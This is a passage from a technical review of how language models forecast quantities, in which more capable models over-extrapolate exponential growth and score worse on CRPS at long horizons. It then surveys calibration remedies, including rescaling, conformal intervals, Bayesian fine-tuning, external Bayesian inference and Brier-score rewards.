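The influenza result is not significantly different from zero, and neither is the correlation of +0.22 for historical flu epidemics, which comes from only seven models. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that the effect should require both faster-than-linear growth and a risk of a sudden break. They think flu does not overshoot enough to produce the effect.

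The 90th percentile accounts for most of the reversal. In the four game quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy at this percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. For measles, it went from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The correlation at the 10th percentile changed much less. More capable models raised the top of their forecast range to follow the growth but left the bottom roughly where it was.

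As in the outbreak example, yes-or-no scores hid the problem. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. Different questions don't explain this result, because it held when the researchers converted the quantile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. The correlation was then +0.50 on the Brier score, compared with −0.51 on CRPS for the same forecasts.

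The long-horizon correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval for the game worlds runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Without treasury forecasts, the correlation for quantities that often decline weakens to −0.26 and is not significant. Many of the models are closely related, but this does not explain the game result, which strengthens to −0.68 when only the most capable model from each of 16 release families is kept. The measles result is more fragile, because removing three Mistral models weakens the correlation at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20.

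### Model size and post-training

More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had different post-training. To separate size from post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They gave the models 100 new epidemics and 100 linear series and had them continue each one ten times. The table shows the median CRPS after 210 steps.

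| Series and model size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Series on which post-training raised the error at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Linear, 70 billion parameters | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Linear, 405 billion parameters | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse still. The smaller tuned model was about as good as its base version on a typical epidemic but far worse on many others. The larger tuned model was usually worse than its base version. Even after the researchers discarded the highest and lowest tenths of results, its mean CRPS was 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases. No simulated population exceeded a million people, although nothing in the models' input indicated this limit.

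The sampling method may have exaggerated these errors. At each step, the researchers sampled only from the most likely continuations that together made up 90% of the probability. Suppose a model gives growth a 5% chance of breaking at each step. Sampling from its full distribution would almost certainly produce a break within 210 steps, but the cutoff could exclude a break every time. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on the most likely answer, so the cutoff may have removed more of the tuned models' less likely continuations. Repeating the experiment without the cutoff would test this explanation. The cutoff can't explain the main results, where the models stated their percentiles directly.

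"Post-training" here also covers everything Meta did to turn the base model into an assistant, so the comparison does not show which part was responsible.

### Telling models what the numbers are

A list of numbers that grows by 10% a step could come from an epidemic, compound interest or an exercise in a mathematics textbook. In the exercise, the growth would continue forever. A model trained on text might therefore be right to extrapolate the growth of unlabelled numbers further than an epidemiologist would. Part of its error on epidemics would then be mismatch error, and telling the model what the numbers represent should reduce it.

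Adding context about a series often raised the correlation between models' capability and their forecasting performance. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. It also went from negative to positive for house prices when they named the city and the price index. But more capable models may remember more about what happened next. The measles test avoids this problem because the added sentence said only that the series showed a communicable disease in a population. At 20 weeks, the correlation rose from −0.50 to −0.08.

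A general warning that the current trend "may or may not continue" helped with house prices, but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

Naming the series made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts. The researchers asked four models what was happening to each country's economy in each of the 12 periods, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses were for Indonesia before its currency collapsed. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still extrapolated the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high.

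The model's median was seven million times too high. This looks more like flawed inference than missing knowledge, because the model's reasoning included the relevant alternative but gave it too little weight. A forecaster may recognize hyperinflation without knowing when it will end, and prices in such a crisis can rise by enormous factors, but it is hard to defend so large an error on those grounds.

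### Overconfidence, a wrong prior or the choice of score

Merrill and colleagues describe the problem as overcommitment to growth. The appendix to their paper gives evidence against interpreting this as growing overconfidence.

If the models' 90th percentiles were right, 90% of outcomes would fall below them. In the game worlds, only 61% did on average at the longest horizon, across the quantities that often decline. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% did. The top of the range was therefore usually too low, and the models as a group were overconfident. More capable models came closer to 90% in both tests (correlations of +0.53 and +0.54), and they gave wider ranges. Newer models also had better coverage in *QuantSightBench*.

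Raising a forecast's 90th percentile can worsen the score even when that limit is usually too low, because a few very large overshoots can outweigh improvements in many other forecasts. When the outcome is 100 cases above the 90th percentile, the pinball loss is 90. An overshoot has to reach 900 cases to produce the same loss, but a forecast that follows exponential growth too far can overshoot by much more. At 10% growth per step, a quantity multiplies by about 490 million in 210 steps, while straight-line growth from the same initial rate would multiply it by 22.

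The measles results fit this account. At 16 weeks, some models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models averaged around 400. The researchers attribute these high scores to routine seasons in which the outcome stayed low. But on average almost four fifths of outcomes were above the forecast's 90th percentile, so the losses from overshooting must come from a minority of forecasts.

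Their Brier scores for yes-or-no measles forecasts support this. More capable models did better at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Since CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, the reversal must come mainly from levels that outcomes rarely reach. The paper recommends testing several high thresholds as an alternative to CRPS, but those tests would miss the problem unless the thresholds were well above the usual outcomes.

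The reversal therefore depends partly on how CRPS treats scale. A forecast can undershoot 300 cases by at most 300, but it can overshoot by any amount. For the game quantities that often decline, the correlation was still −0.49 after the researchers rescaled the scores, so differences in size between series do not fully explain the reversal. But rescaling does not remove the asymmetry between overshooting and undershooting. Scoring the same forecasts on a log scale would show how much of the result depends on that asymmetry.

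CRPS can still be a suitable score. If a city pays for every hospital bed it prepares, a forecast of a million patients costs it much more than a forecast of a thousand. CRPS is also a proper score, so the bold forecasts must have differed from the true distribution, even when they had better coverage.

A wrong prior about growth is the most plausible common cause. It would explain why models forecast exponential series badly, why the error gets worse at long horizons, and why information about the domain often helps. The linear control is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model could extrapolate both kinds of series equally rigidly and make large errors only on the exponential ones.

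The choice of cases also affects the size of the effect. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had broken, and every synthetic epidemic eventually declines. They did not test exponential growth that continued. In the outbreak example, if the only possible outcomes are 300 and 3,000 cases, the bold forecast has the better expected CRPS whenever growth has at least a 32% chance of continuing. A forecaster who does badly on a collection of broken trends might therefore do well across all trends. The game worlds and measles are better evidence because the researchers did not select them for a break. The measles data cover every state season with usable records before the vaccine, a total of 1,339 from 1928 to 1962.

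### Reasoning and newer models

The researchers set reasoning to the lowest available level for the synthetic and real series, but this probably does not explain the result. In the game worlds, where models used their default settings, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned and −0.42 for the full group. With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave three leading models more reasoning on 300 measles series each. GPT-5.1 improved at 8 and 12 weeks, but the three models' scores barely changed at 16 and 20 weeks.

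The tests did not include any of the leading models of late 2026 or the specialized systems that compete with superforecasters. A system that can look up past epidemics or run a simulation might avoid the worst extrapolations. Success on yes-or-no questions is no evidence that it avoids them, because the models in this study also improved on those questions as they became more capable.

### Choosing a forecaster for extreme outcomes

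The right evidence depends on the decision. A hospital that needs to know only whether admissions will exceed its capacity can compare models' Brier scores at that threshold, where a more capable model is probably the better choice. If the consequences depend on the size of the error, the hospital should ask for scored quantile forecasts at the horizon it cares about. The horizon matters because, in the measles forecasts, the more capable models were better at two weeks and worse at 20 weeks.

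For each quantile, the supplier should report the share of outcomes that fell below it, separately for the top and bottom of the range. Coverage alone would have favoured the more capable models here, and average CRPS alone would have hidden that most of their 90th percentiles were too low. The median CRPS and the largest individual errors are also useful, since a few absurd forecasts can determine the average. A 90th percentile doesn't describe one-in-a-hundred events, so anyone worried about them also needs the 99th percentile and enough past forecasts to check it.

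Some tail scores can miss the problem they are supposed to detect. The tail-weighted CRPS in *DeepLévy* (2026), a paper on volatile time series, counts only levels below the forecast's own 10th percentile or above its 90th. For the bold outbreak forecast, this leaves out everything between 400 and 3,600 cases, where 92% of the penalty arises. Using thresholds fixed in advance avoids this omission.

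The test cases should include both trends that continued and trends that broke, and testers should choose them without looking at the outcomes. The forecaster should have the same information, tools and reasoning settings as it will have in use. Benchmark papers often omit these details. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite an audit of 12 such papers that found substantial gaps, including missing descriptions of the software around the model. They also cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so testers should also compare the forecaster with a simple statistical method.

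As of July, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions and new superforecaster predictions to ForecastBench in the fall. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a newer paper on simulated worlds, includes a separate set of tail questions. In a simulated world, as Alexander points out, researchers can replay a saved game many times and observe the whole distribution of outcomes, which they can't do with real events. They could then compare a model's predicted 90th percentile with the actual 90th percentile for that game, instead of judging the forecast by a single outcome.

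## Correcting miscalibrated predictions

If events that a model forecasts at 90% happen only 75% of the time, its users can read 90% as 75% without changing the model. This is the easiest remedy, but it works only if the error is about the same in every case. Other errors call for changing the training mixture or training signal, or for doing the inference outside the network.

### Rescaling stated probabilities

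Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same number, T. Researchers choose the T that minimizes log loss on questions with known answers. If a network's log-odds are twice the correct values, T should be 2, which turns 90% into 75% and 99% into 91%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and then adds b, so it can also correct a bias towards one answer. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.5, 90% becomes 65%, 50% becomes 38% and 10% becomes 17%.

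Both methods need little data. If a model assigns 90% to events that happen 75% of the time, 100 questions with known answers are enough to estimate the scaling factor of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.1. But neither method changes the ranking of the forecasts, so neither can add information to them.

A single factor also fails when the size of the error varies. The counting network with a start-marker weight of 1 needs its log-odds multiplied by 0.63 after a single head, but by 0.96 after 5 heads in 32 flips. If researchers fit T mostly to long contexts, the error in short ones will barely change.

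Xu and colleagues describe a more flexible calibrator that uses a text encoder, so it can treat questions differently and is not limited to a two-number correction. It outperformed fine-tuning the model for forecasting. They recommend comparing any retraining method with an external calibrator given the same data and computing budget, because retraining may only be fixing a distortion that the calibrator could fix with fewer resources. Longer reasoning is not a dependable substitute for calibration. In a prediction-market study that Xu and colleagues cite, reasoning versions of leading models had larger calibration errors.

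### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around a new forecast. Suppose a forecaster has recorded how far each of 99 past outcomes was from its forecast. The 95th smallest of these errors becomes the margin on either side of the next forecast. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the range has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. This holds even if the forecasts are bad, although bad forecasts give wide ranges.

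The guarantee covers the average over all cases. Suppose 1% of cases are severe storms. If the ranges contain 96% of outcomes on other days and none in storms, overall coverage is

0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 0% = 95.04%.

A forecaster can pass a 95% coverage check and still be wrong in every storm, if storms are rare enough. Xu and colleagues report that conformal methods have improved coverage for extreme weather, but they also list failed coverage in the tails as a known problem.

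Calculating a separate margin for storms would solve this if there were enough past storms. A 95% range needs at least 19 of them, and so about 1,900 cases in all. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest error among those storms. A 99% range needs at least 99 storms. The forecaster must also recognize a storm case before the outcome is known, and past storms must resemble future ones.

### Supplying the prior as data

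In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) designed a network that takes its prior from data the user supplies, so the user can change the prior without retraining it. In the mint example, the network would first read flips of 20 other coins from the same mint, then flips of the coin in question. If the other coins all landed heads about half the time, the network should predict a probability of heads close to one half for this coin too.

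Zhu and colleagues trained a small transformer on regression tasks with eight coefficients and varied the prior from one training sequence to the next. Each sequence began with 20 data sets of 50 points, all from tasks drawn from that sequence's prior. For priors within the training range, the network nearly matched a Bayesian calculation that inferred the prior from the same data sets, and ran orders of magnitude faster. The researchers also changed the opening data sets while keeping the target data fixed. The network's predictions changed as they should under a new prior, not as if the extra points were evidence about the target task.

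When target data were scarce, the network did better than the Bayesian calculation on priors outside the training range. The calculation was limited to the range of priors it assumed, while the network apparently extrapolated. A network trained only on nearly normal priors could handle moderately heavy tails, but not priors so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. The Bayesian calculation failed in almost the same cases, so the errors came mainly from the mismatch between training and test priors. Adding heavy-tailed priors to the training mixture fixed them.

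The researchers then predicted real air temperatures. Adding two data sets from the same region but other periods reduced the log loss by 0.31 nats per prediction on test data for both 2019 and 2020. But when they trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second, the extra data sets increased the loss by 7.5 nats. The same data sets had reduced the loss on validation data from the last two weeks of the training half, so anyone using those validation data to choose a model would have picked the one that did worse on the test. A network given a prior can handle a wider range of problems, but it still has to learn how to use the prior from its training mixture.

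### Teaching a language model with a Bayesian's guesses

Nobody can rebuild a language model's training mixture to fix one weakness, but fine-tuning can add examples of good inference. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed, and there are 624 possible users, so an exact Bayesian can keep a probability for each.

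The researchers fine-tuned some models on the user's actual choices and others on the Bayesian's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B matched the user's choice at the end. The Bayesian itself scored 81% on flights.

| Task | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
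| Hotels (no training) | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping (no training) | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian model's guesses are probably better training data than the correct answers because they are less noisy. If the evidence so far gives three flights probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the Bayesian model always recommends the first flight, but the correct answer is one of the other two half of the time, for reasons the model being trained can't infer from that evidence.

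The skill transferred well to hotels, where the problem has the same structure. Web shopping is a stronger test because it uses descriptions of real products and the exact Bayesian answer is hard to write down. On that task, the advantage over training on correct answers was 12 percentage points for Gemma but only 3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Models trained directly on shopping did better still. When 500 recruited people acted as users, the fine-tuned models improved from round to round and did better than the exact Bayesian model, whose assumptions fitted real people badly because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences.

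These results concern accuracy, not calibration. Training a model to predict the Bayesian's top choice does not train it to assign that choice the Bayesian's probability, such as 50%. Fine-tuning on the Bayesian's full probability distribution would be the natural way to teach calibration, but this experiment did not test it.

In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma agreed with the exact Bayesian 84% of the time after training on the Bayesian's guesses, and 69% after training on correct answers. They then used each model's internal values to estimate what it had inferred about the user's tastes, and calculated the best recommendation from that. Using these recommendations raised agreement by only 2 percentage points for the first model, but by 9 for the second. This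 suggests that the model trained on guesses was already making good use of what it had inferred, and that its remaining errors came mostly from the inference itself.

### Moving the inference outside the network

If a language model understands a problem but weighs the evidence badly, standard software can do the weighing. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) proposes four steps:

1. The user describes the problem in plain words and supplies the data.
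2. A language model writes about a thousand formal statistical models of the problem, each with its own prior, in the programming language Stan.
3. Markov chain Monte Carlo calculates the posterior under each of these models.
4. The program averages the posteriors, weighting each by its model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the data in advance.

In symbols,

p(answer | data, description) ≈ Σₙ wₙ p(answer | data, modelₙ), where wₙ is proportional to p(data | modelₙ).

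The user's description affects how often the language model writes each kind of probabilistic model. Domke tested this with a coin that landed heads 14 times in 20 flips, describing it as straight from the US mint, as looking like a standard penny, or as bent. The table shows some of the priors the language model wrote, with exact values for each.

| Description | Prior for the coin's bias | Probability of 14 heads in 20 | Posterior mean |
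|---|---|---|---|
| From the mint | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.50 |
| Looks standard | Beta(60, 60) | 0.043 | 0.53 |
| Looks standard | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.59 |
| Looks standard | Uniform | 0.048 | 0.68 |
| Bent | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.034 | 0.69 |

The third column varies by a factor of only 1.7, so 20 flips provide little evidence for one prior over another. The answer therefore depends mainly on how many models of each kind the language model writes. Domke's final posteriors still differed between the descriptions in sensible directions.

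However, the published weights appear to contain an error. For the coin that looked standard, each uniform model received a weight of about 0.1 and each model with the wider normal prior about 0.03, although the normal prior made the data more probable. Leaving out the constant, about 4, that makes the normal prior integrate to 1 would produce this ratio. Stan normally omits such constants because they don't affect the posterior within a single model, but they matter when comparing models. With exact weights, the Beta(60, 60) models, which were the most common kind for this description, would have pulled the estimate down towards 0.53.

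The same omission may have decided the result in another example, where it rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. A simple average of the models gave a 57% chance of rain the next day, while the weighted average gave 79%, almost entirely because of one model. That model has 21 noise terms, each missing a constant of about 31, so its high weight may be spurious. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) raises the related problem that a model whose prior does not integrate to a finite total has no valid marginal likelihood. Anyone who uses this method should check that every model is normalized.

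The method also takes a lot of computation. Writing 1,024 models took 10 to 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and the software then had to fit each one. Between 83% and 97% of the models ran for the coin problem, but only 192 of 16,384 ran for a harder problem about the distribution of gold in a rod.

Exact weights can still concentrate on a single model when none of the models is right, as they did for a fair coin when the only candidates were coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried stacking instead, which leaves out one observation at a time and chooses the weights whose mixture of models best predicts the omitted observations. For the fair coin, stacking would weight the two candidates about equally and forecast roughly one half.

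The data, expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, floods and wildfires, were heavy-tailed. The original method gave one model at least 99.8% of the weight for each hazard, while stacking gave the leading model between 59% and 76%. But the two methods had almost identical log scores on ten new counties, and both scored about −370 for floods. A score this poor suggests that every candidate model was badly wrong about some counties, which reweighting can't fix. The list of candidates needs models with heavier tails.

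### Rewarding calibrated probabilities

When post-training has caused the overconfidence, the direct remedy is to change the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues, in which a model gives an answer and a confidence c and receives

reward = correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 60% earns 0.36 on average and claiming 100% earns 0.20. In general, an honest model with a chance p of being right earns p², so it also gains by finding better answers.

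The Brier penalty has the advantage of being bounded. Suppose a model's best answer to a hard question has a 20% chance of being right. With a log-loss penalty, giving that answer with 20% confidence would earn an average reward of −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.04 on average and is the better choice. However, the Brier penalty gives only a weak training signal about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and the model predicts 0.1%, the expected Brier score is worse by only 0.00008, so training does little to correct the tenfold error.

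In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to train a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 real events from a prediction market. For several dates before each event was decided, the model searched the news available by that date and gave a forecast, which was scored. On new events, its Brier score (the sum of squared errors over all possible outcomes) fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Guessing uniformly would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, so the original model was only slightly better than guessing on the first benchmark.

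Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, which comes from stating the wrong probability given the evidence it found. Training reduced both gaps, but rescaling can reduce only the reporting gap.

They also show how GRPO, a common training method, can spoil a good reward. GRPO samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Because an event happens only once, all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the forecasts vary slightly around 80%. Their Brier scores differ four times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the surprising outcome gets only a quarter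 of its proper influence relative to the expected one.

Training then pushes the forecast towards 94%, as if the odds were 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Once the forecast reaches 94%, the same calculation gives odds of 64 to 1, and so on towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also go the other way. Subtracting the average without dividing fixes the problem and requires no extra computation. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the top choice was right, so a test of accuracy would have missed the problem.

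*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this division as typical when researchers train models to state confidence in their answers. The effect may differ there because a group can contain both right and wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding forecasts based on single outcomes can teach models to rationalize those outcomes. If a 10% event happens, the reward favors whichever reasoning made it sound likely, even if the evidence at the time did not support that reasoning. Xu and colleagues cite a safer method that groups cases with similar evidence and rewards a forecast for matching how often the event happened in its group. This reduces the effect of luck, but frequencies are noisy in small groups, so rare cases benefit least.

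*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) addresses a third problem, in which an agent's confidence collapses to 0 or 1 during training. It adds a bonus of 4c(1 − c), where c is the agent's confidence, which is largest when c is 50%. The bonus keeps confidence away from the extremes, but it makes the agent worse at ranking its likely successes above its likely failures. It also distorts the confidence the agent reports. With a weight of 0.1, an agent with a 90% chance of success gets the most reward by reporting 79%, so its reported confidence would need rescaling afterwards.

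### Combining forecasts

Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes. If ten equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.2, averaging them reduces the error variance by 72%. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 18%. Xu and colleagues report that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the rest. Discussion between models improved their accuracy only when they were not copies of the same model.

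Averaging forecasts does not remove overconfidence they share, as the results on averaging over prompt orderings showed. An average can also be too cautious. If two forecasters start from even odds and each reaches 80% from separate evidence, their average is 80%, but the combined evidence justifies 94%. Whether a group's average is overconfident or too cautious depends on how much evidence its members share, so researchers should use past cases to rescale the average, as they would for a single forecast.

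### Choosing and checking a remedy

Rescaling takes so little effort that it makes sense to try it first and measure the remaining error. Once tests have identified the cause of that error, the table shows which other remedies fit it.

| Diagnosed cause | Remedy to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds wrong by the same factor everywhere | Temperature or Platt scaling | A hundred or more answered cases |
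| Error differs between recognizable groups | Separate scaling or conformal ranges for each group | Enough past cases in the rarest group |
| Mismatch or a wrong prior | Add the missing tasks to the training mixture, supply related data sets, or name the domain in the prompt | Retraining or a longer context |
| Evidence gets the wrong weight | Leave the calculation to standard software, or fine-tune on an exact Bayesian's answers to similar problems | Fitting many models, or building a simulated task |
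| Training rewarded only correct answers | Add a Brier penalty, without dividing by the standard deviation | Many resolved questions and a new training run |
| Errors vary between runs, orderings or models | Average the forecasts, then rescale | One full forecast per member |
| Unfinished training or too small a network | Train longer or enlarge the network | Computing power |

A remedy that improves the average can make rare cases worse. Suppose a model is overconfident in ordinary cases but correctly states 99% in a rare group. A T of 2 reduces those forecasts to 91% and adds 0.09 bits to the expected loss on each. A check on the cases that matter therefore needs its own procedure:

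1. Define the rare cases in advance, using only what the forecaster can see.
2. Collect new examples of them deliberately, and keep these out of the data used to fit the correction. If a set of ranges really had only 90% coverage, 29 cases in a row without a miss would occur less than 5% of the time. Finding 29 examples of a 1% group by random sampling would take about 2,900 cases.
3. Compare the log loss before and after the correction, separately for the rare cases and the rest. For ranges, compare coverage and width.
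4. Repeat the test on data from a later period or another place. The temperature experiment failed only when the season changed.
5. If there are too few real examples, use simulated ones with known probabilities, and tell users that no real cases have confirmed the correction.
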